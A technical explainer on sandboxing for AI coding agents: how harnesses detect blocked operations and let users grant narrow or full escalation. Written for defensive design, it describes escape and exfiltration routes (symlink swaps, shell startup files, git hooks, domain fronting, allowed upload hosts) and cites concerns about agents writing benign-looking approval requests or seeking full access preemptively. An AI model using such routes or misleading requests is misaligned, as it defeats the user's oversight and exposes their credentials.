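# Granting a Sandboxed Command More Access After It Is Blocked

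## Sandboxes, blocked operations and requests for more access

A sandbox is a set of limits on what a running program, and any programs it starts, can reach on a computer or over the network. The operating system enforces the limits, sometimes with a network proxy, a separate program that outgoing connections must pass through. The idea is much older than AI agents. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, includes a definition from March 2000 that gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run in a visitor's browser. A broader definition in the same entry covers any controlled environment that lets potentially malicious software access only the system resources it is authorised to use.

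A plain sandbox only blocks an action. AI coding agents have popularized a design in which the tool also detects the block and offers to grant the missing permission for that command. Phone operating systems had a similar feature earlier, the prompt that appears when an app first tries to use the camera.

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, runs the model's commands on the user's machine, applies the sandbox, shows prompts and passes the output back to the model. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI (command-line interface) are also harnesses.

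A sandbox's policy is the list of files, network hosts and other resources that it allows or denies. Default policies differ a good deal between products, so knowing that a command ran in a sandbox reveals rather little about what it could access unless the policy is also known. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access and with writes limited to the project the user has open. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a default macOS profile that also limits writes to the project but leaves the network open. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It then limits writes to the working directory and a temporary one and starts with an empty list of allowed network domains, but sandboxed commands can read almost everything on the machine.

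A blocked operation is a single file, network or system action that the operating system or the proxy refuses because the policy does not allow it. The command usually receives an ordinary error, such as "Operation not permitted", and then either fails or continues without completing that action. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents under limits built from standard Linux mechanisms. The agents met each limit only as a native runtime failure, with no notice that a policy had caused it. Ordinary work can require something the policy forbids, so a blocked operation is not a sign that anything hostile has happened. Seven of the study's 89 tasks had no solution that complied with the strictest policy.

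### Why an agent's commands need limits

A command typed at a terminal normally runs with all of the user's access. It can read the user's documents and private keys, delete them, or send them to any address on the internet. The usual safeguard is that the user knows roughly what the command does. That safeguard is weak with a coding agent, because the model writes the command and the user may never read it.

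Anthropic warns about software packages that contain harmful code, build scripts with security holes, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page for the model to follow. All of these can cause problems even if the model has no bad aims, and some problems can occur without an attacker. When it introduced a later safety feature, Anthropic attributed a set of incidents to the model being overeager and taking initiative that the user had not intended.

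File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a compromised agent can send out SSH keys, the files used to log in to other machines, if the network is open. If the file system is open, the agent can tamper with system resources to gain network access.

A sandbox's limits apply to the running process and every process it starts, however the command is worded. By contrast, a filter that inspects only the text of each command can miss dangerous ones. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives two examples. A rule against commands that begin with `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories, does not catch the same deletion wrapped in `bash -c` or placed inside a script. A rule that bars the agent's file-reading tool from the SSH directory does not stop the agent from reading the same files with `cat`, which prints a file's contents.

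In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules.

### What a command can touch, and when the tool must ask

The UT Austin slides reduce every permission system to two questions, what the agent can access and when it must ask. Products often blur the two, partly because one dialog box may handle both. Codex has a separate setting for each. The sandbox mode sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it.

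The sandbox's limits and the approval policy are independent settings. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a mode called `workspace-write`, in which commands can change files inside the project. If a user combines it with the approval policy `on-request`, Codex stops and asks when it needs to go beyond the boundary. With the policy `never`, Codex does what it can inside the same boundary without showing a prompt. Claude Code also offers two sandbox modes with identical file and network limits. One approves sandboxed commands automatically, and the other puts them through the regular permission checks.

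Changing the sandbox boundary also changes how often the agent needs approval. With Codex's approval policy set to `on-request`, editing a project file requires approval in `read-only` mode but not in `workspace-write` mode. OpenAI presents this as a main benefit of sandboxing, since users are interrupted less often when the sandbox already allows routine work.

An escalation request is a request for access beyond the current policy, made for a particular command. The reviewer, who may be a person or a separate model, approves or refuses it. An approval can take two forms. A narrow grant adds named resources, such as one directory or one host, while the command stays in the sandbox. Full escalation runs the command outside the sandbox, so a command that needed one directory gets all of the user's access. The two may look much alike to a person approving the request, even though full escalation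 lets the command do far more.

### Four times to settle permission

Designs differ in when they settle the second question. The earliest approach is an up-front policy, which fixes the permissions before any command exists and does not offer to widen them after a block. The study by Davidovich and colleagues used limits of this kind. Claude Code can work this way if the user turns on two settings, one that refuses every host outside the allowed list without asking the user and one that stops the model from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. An up-front policy can also set different permissions for different phases. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase has network access so that it can install the software a project depends on, and the agent then works offline by default. OpenAI removes any stored secrets before the agent's phase begins.

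A system can also ask for approval before every command. The reviewer then has to judge the command from its text alone, before there is any evidence of what it will touch. Claude Code's original default came close to this. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as requiring approval for every file write and shell command. Manual mode preserves most of that behaviour. Codex's `untrusted` policy is milder: it lets known-safe read operations run and asks before running anything else.

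Claude Code has since made auto mode its default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new terminal sessions in recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, takes over the user's job of reviewing actions before they run.

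The third time is when the agent predicts that a command will need more access. The request still comes before the command runs, but it names the extra access the command is likely to need. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model attaches a list of hosts to the command, for example `registry.npmjs.org`, and the classifier reviews the list and the command together. Approval opens those hosts to that one command while it runs. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, also shows its sandbox prompt before the action starts. The prompt can request access to specific hosts or file paths, or permission to run without a sandbox.

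An agent can wrongly predict that the sandbox will block a command, and the harness can contribute to the error. A thread on the forum of another code editor, Cursor, titled *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions*, describes an agent that requested full access on the first attempt for commands that the sandbox could run. A reply gave as the probable cause a message that Cursor added to the result of every sandboxed command, suggesting that the model request all permissions if it thought the sandbox had caused a failure. After seeing this message often enough, the model stopped trying the sandbox first. This is a single anecdote, but it is plausible that the model began applying advice about blocked commands to commands it had not yet tried.

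The last of the four times is after a block. The command runs under the existing policy, and a request goes to the reviewer only after the sandbox refuses something. The request can then be based on the command's failed attempt to reach a particular resource. In Claude Code, when the sandbox blocks a network connection, the harness names the refused host in the command's result. The model may then retry the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, which is full escalation. For hosts outside the allowed list, Claude Code can also keep the command waiting in the sandbox while someone decides whether to allow the connection.

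A single product can use all four times of asking, as Claude Code does, and what happens at one can inform another. In auto mode, the harness refuses a connection to any host that no approved command has listed, without showing a prompt. The refusal names the host, so the model can predict that the next run will need it and runs the command again with that host added to the command's list.

### The basic loop in Gemini CLI

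Gemini CLI has perhaps the simplest version of asking for more access after a block, which Google calls sandbox expansion. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) show that it arrived on Linux and Windows in version 0.37.0, on 8 April 2026. Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) set 18 June as the date Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, in favour of a successor. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and holders of paid API keys kept their access.

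Google describes the loop in three steps:

1. *Detection.* Gemini CLI detects that a command has failed because the sandbox denied it something, such as a restricted file path or network access.
2. *Request.* A dialog box headed "Sandbox Expansion Request" opens and lists the additional permissions that the command needs, for instance specific directories.
3. *Approval.* If the user agrees, Gemini CLI runs the command with the extended permissions, and the extension holds for that run.

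This is a narrow grant, as defined above, because the command gains listed permissions and the sandbox stays in place. Without the loop, the user has to do the same work by hand. Google advises users who see "Operation not permitted" to try a more permissive profile or add directories to the sandbox's configuration. Either would solve the immediate problem, but would also give the extra access to later commands that don't need it.

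Gemini CLI also identifies some commands in advance as needing extra permissions, and shows the sandbox expansion dialog for them before anything fails. Google gives `npm install` as an example. The loop can therefore start with either a block or a prediction, and the request and approval that follow are the same in both cases.

### An invented example: `npm install`

The case below is invented. It describes no particular product and no real incident.

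A coding agent working on a JavaScript project runs `npm install`, which uses the package manager npm to download the third-party packages the project depends on. The harness runs the command in a sandbox whose policy allows writes only inside the project, blocks network access, and prevents the command from reading credential files. The first two limits resemble Codex's defaults. The third is stricter than Claude Code's default, which lets sandboxed commands read credential files unless the user lists them as protected.

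On the first run, the sandbox blocks npm when it tries to write to its package cache, which keeps copies of downloads in a folder outside the project.

On the second run, npm tries to connect to the package registry, the server that supplies the packages. The sandbox blocks the connection.

On the third run, an install script, a small program that came with one of the downloaded packages, tries to read a cloud credentials file. The sandbox blocks the read.

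## Detecting and recording what the sandbox blocked

When the sandbox blocks npm's write to its cache, as in the invented example, the operating system returns an error to npm but doesn't separately notify the harness. Before the harness can offer more access, it has to establish that a block happened and which resource was involved. The available evidence depends on the operating system and how the sandbox works, and some of the best evidence on Linux requires privileges that an ordinary user account lacks.

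### Exit codes and error text

Every command finishes with an exit code, a number that is 0 for success and normally something else for failure. Most programs also print error messages. The harness already collects both for the model, so this evidence requires no extra work and is available on every system.

It is also the least precise. The operating system gives the program an error number, and the programmer decides what to print in response. One program may print "Permission denied" with the full path, while another prints only that the installation failed. Few programs print a process ID or the time of the refusal. Long output can also crowd out the useful line. Codex keeps at most 1 MiB of combined output. *Commit Graph* (Bolin et al., 2026), a history of changes to Codex's code, describes a January 2026 change that reserves about two-thirds of that space for error messages when regular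 output competes for it.

On Linux, the error message may not show that a sandbox blocked the command. Anthropic uses a tool called bubblewrap to isolate Claude Code's commands there, and OpenAI's *linux sandbox* describes Codex as using it too. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system by attaching chosen directories at chosen places. A program that tries to open a file in a directory left out of the view gets "No such file or directory", and one that tries to write to a directory attached as read-only gets "Read-only file system". The kernel, the core of the operating system, would return the same errors for a file that never existed or a disk that nobody could write to. It doesn't evaluate a sandbox rule when it returns these errors, so it has no denial to log.

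### The macOS sandbox log

The macOS sandbox, Seatbelt, records violations in the system log, not in the program's own output, according to Chromium's *Sandbox Debugging*, a guide for the browser's developers. The code of nono, a command-line sandboxing tool, includes a sample entry: `Sandbox: cat(1234) deny(1) file-read-data /Users/test/.ssh/id_rsa`. It contains the process name, process ID, operation and full path, and the log adds a time.

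An accurate list of denials can still be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *debug sandbox* introduced a Codex debugging command that prints sandbox denials. In its example, the shell tries to create `foo.txt` in the user's home directory, and the command prints four denials. Two are for writing to terminal devices and one is for reading a system setting. Only the last, for creating `foo.txt`, explains the error that the user sees.

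A command as short as `cat` can also finish before the log system delivers the entry. nono reads the log live and, if it has found no entries by the time the command ends, searches the previous ten seconds of log history. That search keeps only file denials. It also doesn't run if the live stream found any entry, so nono may record only one of a command's two denials.

### Linux audit records for Landlock

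Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself and everything it starts. Unlike a directory that bubblewrap leaves out, a path that Landlock denies still exists, and the kernel can log the refusal. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), each log record includes the ID of the Landlock domain (the set of restrictions in force), the missing access right, and the path or network port. An accompanying record gives the process, the system call it made (a request to the kernel, such as to open a file), and the result.

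In one of Salaün's examples, a sandboxed shell tries to overwrite `/etc/passwd`. The log contains a denial for that file and another for the terminal device `/dev/tty`. When the kernel releases the domain, a final record gives the total number of denials, in this case two.

A coding agent's commands would usually be missing from these logs. The Linux man-pages' *landlock_restrict_self(2)* explains that by default the kernel logs denials only for a program that sandboxed itself. If that program starts a different one, as a harness does for every command, the kernel doesn't log the new program's denials unless the developer sets a flag. Because too many entries could hide the important ones, the manual recommends the flag only when every program in the sandbox is likely to comply with its limits, which can't be assumed of an agent's commands.

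Landlock also produces trace events, a separate debugging stream that is unaffected by these logging defaults. Salaün's *Landlock Trace Events* (2026) shows a denied attempt to read `/etc/passwd`, which the trace records with the path and a field marking the denial as absent from the audit log. The audit log and trace events both require elevated privileges and cover the whole machine. Salaün warns that they expose file paths from every Landlock-sandboxed process and are not designed for unprivileged monitoring of a single sandbox. They suit an administrator better than a harness running under a user's account. Codex keeps Landlock only as a legacy fallback to bubblewrap, so its default file limits on Linux would mostly not generate these records.

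### Notifications before a system call runs

Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls. With its notification option, the kernel pauses a selected call before executing it and notifies a supervising process. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the notification includes the call's number and arguments, the ID of the thread that made it, and a unique value for matching the reply to the call. The notification has no timestamp, so the supervisor has to record the time itself. The pause could also give a reviewer time to decide whether to allow the call.

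Finding the path takes more work because the file name argument is only an address in the program's memory, and the supervisor has to read the name from there. It must then check that the call is still waiting, because the program may have abandoned the call and reused the memory. The filter cannot read the name, so a harness that only needs to detect attempts to open a few forbidden files would receive notifications about every file-opening call, including the permitted ones.

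The manual also warns against using notifications to enforce a security policy, because an attacker could change the path after it is checked but before the call proceeds. Something else has to enforce the limits. Sakkinen describes Landstrip, a sandbox for coding agents that combines Landlock with seccomp notifications on Linux. This fits the manual's advice, since Landlock checks the path the kernel finally uses. However, the notification records only the attempt, so if the supervisor lets the call continue and Landlock then refuses it, the notification does not include the refusal.

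### Network proxy logs

A filtering proxy decides what to block, so it can record a refusal exactly and immediately. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the company's own settings, under which the proxy always blocks `pastebin.com` and automatically allows `*.openai.com`. The proxy needs the hostname to apply either rule, and it can log that name with the port and the time. Claude Code's proxy also decides by hostname and does not decrypt traffic, so for an encrypted connection it cannot record which page a command requested or what data it tried to send.

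A connection to the proxy doesn't identify the command that made it unless the harness adds an identifier. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, part of a guide to building agents, gives some Go programs as an example. If the sandbox permits network access only through the proxy, direct connections from these programs fail and the proxy doesn't log them.

| Evidence | Path or host | Process | Time of refusal | When it arrives | Main gap |
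|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code and error text | If the program prints it | Rarely | Rarely | During the run or at exit | Programs can handle an error silently |
| macOS sandbox log | Path or other resource | Name and ID | Yes | Sometimes after exit | Late entries and harmless denials |
| Landlock audit records | Path or port | Name and ID | Yes | When the kernel logs the denial | Privileges; off by default for launched programs |
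| Seccomp notification | Path, after reading memory | Thread ID | Supervisor adds the attempt's time | Before the call runs | No final result |
| Proxy log | Host and port | Only with an added identifier | Yes | At the refusal | File access and direct connections |

### How sandbox tools collect and pass on violations

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime is an open-source library for confining commands. On macOS it monitors the system log and adds the violations it finds to a list called `SandboxViolationStore`. It has no equivalent on Linux. Grida, which audited version 0.0.65, notes that finding violations there requires `strace`, a program that prints another program's system calls, or something similar.

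vx's *src/exec/sandbox-runtime.ts* shows how this difference affects a tool built on the library. vx runs software build tasks. On macOS, it marks a task as failed if the store contains any violation, even if the task itself reported success. On Linux, it depends on the task failing when a file appears to be missing. The vx documentation acknowledges that a tool can catch the error and keep running, and proposes optional detection with `strace` as a later addition. The same task with the same policy could therefore fail on a Mac and pass on Linux.

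The macOS rule fails a task for any violation, so it would count even denials that did not cause the visible error. OpenAI's `foo.txt` example included three such denials.

nono returns a list of up to 50 violations, each with an operation and a target, and removes duplicates. It accepts a log entry if the process ID matches the command it started or if the process name is the same. This excludes denials from unrelated apps such as Safari. It can also exclude the one that matters most in the npm example, because an install script runs as a separate process with its own ID and often a different name.

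Koda, a coding agent with a sandbox library called koda-sandbox, is designed to pass violations to the model. Each record includes a time and a type, such as a file read or an outbound connection, and may include the target and the command responsible. The library formats the records as a short block for the command's error output, with lines such as `deny file-write* /Users/me/.ssh/id_rsa`. It keeps only the latest 100 records, partly so that a command stuck in a loop cannot fill the model's input with thousands of repeats.

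Comments in Koda's code describe the target as "an advisory hint, not a precise audit log", because the format differs between macOS versions, and bubblewrap reports paths for only some calls. A model should take this into account before asking for access to that path, though the target is still more specific evidence than "installation failed".

### Codex's guess from exit codes and error text

Codex has used exit codes and error text to judge whether the sandbox likely blocked a command, in a function named `is_likely_sandbox_denied`. Originally, a failing exit code was enough. But the search tool `grep` normally returns 1 when it finds no match, and OpenAI acknowledged in an early source comment that such a search could look like a sandbox denial. Codex still asked the user in every case whether to retry without the sandbox, so a mistaken detection also led to an offer of full escalation.

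Bolin and colleagues record two changes to Codex in August 2025. First, Codex stopped asking users to approve a rerun after exit code 127, which means the shell could not find the command. The developer explained that users often complained about approving commands again after failures unrelated to the sandbox. Two days later, Codex also stopped offering to rerun commands that had timed out, since removing the sandbox almost never makes a slow command faster.

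After those changes, most other failures still counted as blocks. OpenAI's *bug: sandbox denied error logs*, a change from October 2025, reversed the default, so that Codex needed positive evidence. The new check worked as follows:

1. If the command ran without a sandbox or returned 0, Codex did not count it as blocked.
2. Codex also ruled out exit codes 2, 126 and 127, which the code describes as misuse of shell builtins, permission denied and command not found.
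3. It then searched the output for "operation not permitted", "permission denied", "read-only file system", "seccomp", "sandbox" or "landlock". Any of these was enough for it to infer a block.
4. If it found none, it checked on Linux for the exit code left by SIGSYS, the signal with which seccomp can kill a process for making a forbidden call. Without that code, it treated the failure as ordinary.

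The `grep` with no match now passes without a prompt, because it returns 1 and prints nothing. One of the tests added with the change covers this combination.

The new rules also miss some real blocks. When `grep` cannot read a file, it normally prints "Permission denied" and returns 2, an exit code that Codex rules out before checking the text. The list of phrases also lacks "No such file or directory", the error produced by a path that bubblewrap has hidden. Adding it would catch those blocks but would also match every mistyped file name. A longer list would not solve this, because the error text is the same in both cases.

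Blocked network requests were easier to detect because the proxy itself refused them. In February 2026, OpenAI added structured network decisions to Codex so that the code running a command could use the proxy's decision directly. Linux had no similarly simple way to detect blocked file access.

### A normal failure read as a block

Suppose an agent runs `git push` and the remote server rejects the user's login key with "Permission denied (publickey)". The command had all the network access it needed. Under the October 2025 rules, Codex would still find a matching phrase in the error message and treat the failure as a likely sandbox denial. If the user agreed to run the command outside the sandbox, the server would reject the key again.

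A project's name can cause the same mistake. If a test fails and prints the path `/work/sandbox-demo/test.js`, the word "sandbox" is enough to trigger an approval prompt. The extra prompt wastes time, and approving it can have a larger effect. In the early Codex code, approving a command for the session let later runs of it proceed outside the sandbox, so a failed search could lead to standing access that the command never needed.

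A violation log helps here, but a denial in the log did not necessarily cause the failure. For example, a shell might be unable to write to `/dev/tty` during a test that fails because of a programming error. The denial is much more likely to be the cause if the denied path also appears in the error message, or if the program's last failed call was for that path.

### A block hidden by a successful exit

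The opposite error can be harder to notice because the command appears to succeed. For example, `cat january.csv february.csv | wc -l` joins two files and counts their lines. If the sandbox blocks `february.csv`, `cat` prints an error and passes on only the lines from January, which `wc` counts successfully. A shell normally uses the exit code of the last program in the chain, so the whole command returns 0. Codex's check would stop at that 0, even though the output contains "Permission denied". The model might take the error message into account, but if it uses only the number, it will report January's count as the total for both months.

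Some programs don't print an error when the sandbox blocks them. A build tool that can't read an optional configuration file outside the project may treat the file as missing and use its defaults. The build then succeeds with the wrong settings, and the user may not discover this until much later.

In the npm example, the install script might try to read the cloud credentials, get an error and exit normally. The installation would then succeed, and the user would not need to grant anything. The attempt would still be worth knowing about, because a package that tries to read cloud credentials may be malicious. A harness that checks for blocks only after a command fails would miss the attempt.

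For this reason, a harness should also check violation records after commands that succeed. It can attach any denial to the result, as Koda's format allows, without having to ask for more access each time. The model then has a reason to check whether the output is complete.

### Matching a record to the right command

Agents often run several commands at once, and a shared log can mix up their denials. Koda keeps denials in one store for its whole process and empties it between commands. If two commands overlap, Koda could attribute a denial from the one still running to the one that finished first, unless each record identifies its command. Grida found a related problem in sandbox-runtime 0.0.65, which keeps its network policy and proxies in state shared by the whole process, so one copy cannot enforce separate network grants for concurrent commands.

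Codex avoided part of this problem by asking the user about destinations instead of individual attempts. An earlier design put an identifier for each attempt in the proxy credentials. Bolin and colleagues describe how OpenAI removed the identifier in February 2026 and grouped network requests by host, protocol and port. Three simultaneous calls, two of them to the same destination, now produce two prompts. This is sensible if the user is deciding whether a destination is acceptable in general, but a grant meant for one command still requires linking the refusal to that command.

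A harness can make that connection by combining techniques from these tools:

1. *Label the run before it starts.* The harness gives each run an ID and its own sandbox identity. With Landlock this is a separate domain, whose ID the kernel does not reuse while the machine stays on. On macOS, the harness can generate a Seatbelt profile that adds the run ID as a message to its deny rules. For network access, it can use a separate proxy or separate proxy credentials.

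2. *Track the processes.* The harness notes the first process ID and follows every process that the command starts, with start and end times. OpenAI's macOS debugging tool does this but can miss very short-lived processes. The times matter because an operating system can give an old process ID to a new program.

3. *Match on the most specific identifier.* A domain ID, profile message or proxy credential comes first. A process ID is good evidence if the denial occurred while that process was running. A matching name and a similar time are weak evidence, especially when several commands all run as `node` or `bash`.

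4. *Wait for late records.* The harness keeps the run open briefly after the command exits. With Landlock, it can compare the number of records it received with the total in the domain's final record. A shortfall means that some denials are missing from the log, perhaps because of a filter or a full audit queue.

5. *Compare the denial with the outcome.* The harness checks whether the denied path or host appears in the command's error. It keeps a denial during a successful run, and it doesn't treat a failed run with no denial as a block solely because the exit code was not 0.

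6. *Leave uncertain records unassigned.* If two installations share a proxy and both use `registry.npmjs.org`, a refusal without a run ID could belong to either. The harness can show the refusal without naming a command, or run one installation alone if repeating it is safe.

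## Deciding which permission to ask for

After the harness matches a denial to a command and identifies what the sandbox refused, someone still has to decide which permission to request. For example, if the sandbox blocks npm from writing to its cache, the model could ask for write access to one folder or for permission to run npm without a sandbox.

### Codex's three settings for a command

Each shell command that the model sends to Codex has a setting for how it should relate to the sandbox. *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics*, a March 2026 change to Codex's code, documents the three values:

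- `UseDefault` runs the command under the current policy.
- `RequireEscalated` requests full escalation.
- `WithAdditionalPermissions` requests a narrow grant for that command only.

In Codex's restricted sandbox modes, a command with the first setting normally runs without a prompt unless Codex classifies it as dangerous, because the sandbox stops anything the policy forbids. If a command has either of the other settings, Codex prompts for approval under the `on-request` approval policy and rejects the request under any other approval policy.

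The March change also dealt with a misleading function name. `requires_additional_permissions` returned true for full escalation as well as for narrow grants, so a developer could easily misread the security checks that used it. OpenAI added two functions with clearer names and left Codex's behaviour unchanged.

Codex had full escalation before it had the narrow grant. Hurd (2026) introduced the narrow grant on 24 February in *Agent IDE*, a copy of Codex's code, with writing to a specific folder as the example. Three days later, the model's instructions for `on-request` were still to rerun an important command outside the sandbox if the sandbox had caused it to fail.

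*Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* (daniel-oai, 2026) extended that instruction to likely network blocks. In the test, Codex had to build a small Rust program and install one dependency. The download failed with "Could not resolve host: index.crates.io". The model could mistake this for a temporary network fault and give up. The revised instructions list failed host lookups, registry errors and failed downloads as reasons to request full escalation. This should help with the silent failures, but a real registry outage can produce the same errors, and leaving the sandbox won't fix that. Even when the sandbox is responsible, access to a few hosts would usually be enough.

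Claude Code can ask the user to allow a single new domain, but after other sandbox failures, such as a blocked file write, the model's documented option is to retry the command outside the sandbox. If a tool such as npm needs to write outside the project, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* recommends adding the path to the settings instead of excluding the tool from the sandbox. This keeps the tool in the sandbox, but the user has to edit the settings, and later commands also get the extra access.

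### What each grant allows `npm install` to do

In the invented `npm install` example, the sandbox first blocks a write to the package cache. Suppose the model requests full escalation and the user agrees because a package cache sounds harmless. On the second run, npm fills its cache, connects to the registry and starts the install script, all with the user's full access. The script reads the cloud credentials file and can send the contents to any address. The user sees no further prompt because no sandbox is there to block the connection or the read.

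With narrow grants, the user first approves writes to `~/.npm`, the cache folder. The sandbox then blocks the registry connection, and the user approves `registry.npmjs.org`. On the third run, the download succeeds and the install script tries to read the credentials. Neither grant covers that file, so the sandbox blocks the read, which gives the user a good reason to find out what the package is doing.

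The narrow route takes an extra approval and an extra run. A harness can avoid some of this by requesting together the permissions it expects a command to need. Gemini CLI, which recognises `npm install` in advance, could list the cache folder and the registry in one request and still leave out the credentials. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists `registry.npmjs.org` among the domains sandboxed commands can reach by default, so the second block wouldn't occur in Cursor. The model can also avoid the first request by running `npm install --cache .npm-cache`, which keeps the cache inside the project.

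Narrow grants protect the credentials only if the original policy already protects them. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the file system in Zed and can read files outside the project in Cursor. In either product, the install script might read the credentials without requesting more access, although the network limits would still restrict where it could send them.

A grant, like the rest of the policy, covers every process the command starts, so the install script also gets write access to the npm cache.

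### Choosing how much access to request

Zed's *Sandboxing* describes five types of request. For `npm install`, they would have these effects:

| Request | Effect on `npm install` |
|---|---|
| Specific hosts | npm and its scripts can reach the named registry |
| Any host | They can also send data anywhere |
| Specific write paths | They can fill the cache folder |
| Unrestricted writes | They can also change personal files and shell startup files, but not Git metadata |
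| No sandbox | They have all of the user's access |

Zed recommends the narrowest request that lets the task continue. This is often a request for a directory, because a program may create many files whose names the harness can't predict, as npm does in its cache. Granting access to the user's entire home directory would also work, but an install script could then add a command to `.bashrc`, a file the shell runs when it starts. That command would run outside the sandbox the next time the user opened a terminal.

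Anthropic gives a similar warning about system configuration and folders that contain executable programs. Write access to them can let a program gain full access later. Read access carries a different risk, because a program can copy a secret without changing anything.

For network access, the request can name one host or use a wildcard. In Codex's network rules, an exact host matches only itself. `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, while `**.example.com` matches both. A plain `*` allows any public host that another rule does not deny.

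Allowing even a single host can give a program broad access. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` may let a program send data out; anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. Because Claude Code's proxy filters by hostname, a program may also be able to use domain fronting, in which it names an allowed site but directs the encrypted request to another site behind the same provider.

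Sometimes the sandbox can't enforce the narrower permission. Zed on Windows runs its sandbox through WSL, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs, where it can only allow or block all network access, so an agent that needs one host has to ask for all of them. Cursor users can allow reads of `~/notes/*.md`, but Cursor can't apply file patterns to sandboxed commands, so it lets them read the whole `~/notes` folder. The prompt should then show the access that the sandbox will actually provide.

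The path in the prompt also has to lead to the same place when the sandbox starts. Zed describes an attack that uses a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another location:

1. An agent already has write access to `/foo` and asks for write access to `/foo/bar`. The user agrees, since the request seems to add nothing.
2. After the user clicks "allow", a second agent replaces `/foo/bar` with a link to `/home/alice`.
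3. Without a further check, the sandbox follows the link and makes Alice's home directory writable. The first agent can then add an attacker's login key.

The gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed detects the swap and does not run the command. On Linux, Zed can open the directory in advance and keep a reference to the directory itself, so replacing the path doesn't redirect the grant.

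### Access that no request can obtain

Some access is dangerous enough that a product may not offer it as a narrow grant. In Zed, an agent can't request write access to `.git`, the folder where Git stores a project's history and settings. The folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed agent could write a hook, that hook could run outside the sandbox the next time the user makes a commit. Approving a wider path, or even unrestricted writes, does not make an existing `.git` folder writable.

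Zed's prohibition is meant to stop one kind of escape, but it covers all Git metadata, including the files that Git updates during an ordinary commit. It applies only inside the sandbox, so an agent in Zed's sandboxed terminal can run `git commit` only if the user approves full escalation, which runs the command without a sandbox. Cursor's list of protected paths is a better fit for an agent that commits its own work, because it names `.git/config` and `.git/hooks`, the parts that can make Git run other programs, instead of the whole folder.

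Zed also acknowledges gaps in its protection. On Linux, Zed works out the file restrictions when it creates the sandbox, so an agent with access to an ordinary folder could create a new `.git` there. An agent could also add a submodule, a Git project nested inside the main one, and control its metadata.

Codex makes `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only by default inside writable folders. Users can add other restrictions. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives the example of a project that is writable except for its `.env` files, which often contain passwords. The denial still applies when a broader rule allows access to the surrounding folder.

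Combining grants with denials requires some care in the code. Bolin explains in *Agent IDE* that Codex could lose explicit denials when it added permissions for a command. It might then treat the policy as allowing writes everywhere and skip the operating system's sandbox. The fix preserves the denials when Codex adds permissions.

A denial in a policy file can also just mean that the agent has to ask first. In the forum thread *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a Cursor user had set the network policy to deny every host. The agent could still request network access, and the user's approval overrode the policy. The user found no setting to forbid such requests and asked for a strict mode. If users want a limit that nobody can waive during a session, the product needs to distinguish it from a default that approval can override. Claude Code does this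 for full escalation with a setting that disables retries outside the sandbox.

### Who writes the request

In Gemini CLI, the harness detects the need for more access and lists the permissions. Codex leaves more to the model, which chooses one of the three settings and writes a justification. OpenAI's instructions ask for a short question, such as whether the user wants to download and install the project's dependencies. They also tell the model not to message the user first, so this question may be the only explanation the user gets. Zed also requires the agent to give a reason.

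The harness has better evidence of what the sandbox blocked, while the model usually has more information about why the command matters to the task. However, the model also has an incentive to get approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The paper adds that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks benign.

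A reason can also be wrong without any intent to mislead. *Agent IDE* (Chen, 2026) includes a sample Codex request from a test of a new field that lists the requested permissions. The question in the request is whether to allow a new file outside the project, and the command would create that file, but the permissions field contains `network: true` and no file access. A user who approved the request after reading only the question would grant network access to a command that needed to write a file.

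The harness could prevent this mismatch by filling in the resource from the denial record and having the model write only the explanation. If the model asks for more than the blocked resource, the harness could show the difference. This works less well when the sandbox leaves no precise record, as when bubblewrap hides a directory. The prompt should then present the resource as a guess.

### What the prompt should show

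A reviewer needs to see the exact command and the directory it will run in, since `npm install` can do different things in two projects. The reviewer also needs to see the requested access, with full paths or hostnames, and the blocked operation that led to the request. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build their own interface to Codex, covers most of this information. A request can include the command, its directory, a reason and, for network access, the host and protocol. It can also list additional permissions, with absolute file paths, but this list is experimental and Codex sends it only to interfaces that opt in.

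The guide lists no separate field for the file denial that triggered the request. The user may learn about the denial from the reason, if the model includes it there. Zed advises users to ask the agent why it needs access after a block, but showing the denial in the prompt would immediately give them part of the answer.

OpenAI warns developers not to rely on the command text in a network prompt as a meaningful preview. The connection may come from a program that the command started indirectly, so the destination host is more useful. Cursor's prompt for reading a file outside the project shows the full path and the reason for the request.

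The reviewer should also be able to tell which words came from the agent. Here is an invented prompt for the npm cache block:

| Field | What the user sees | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `npm install` in `/home/alice/shop` | Written by the model, copied exactly by the harness |
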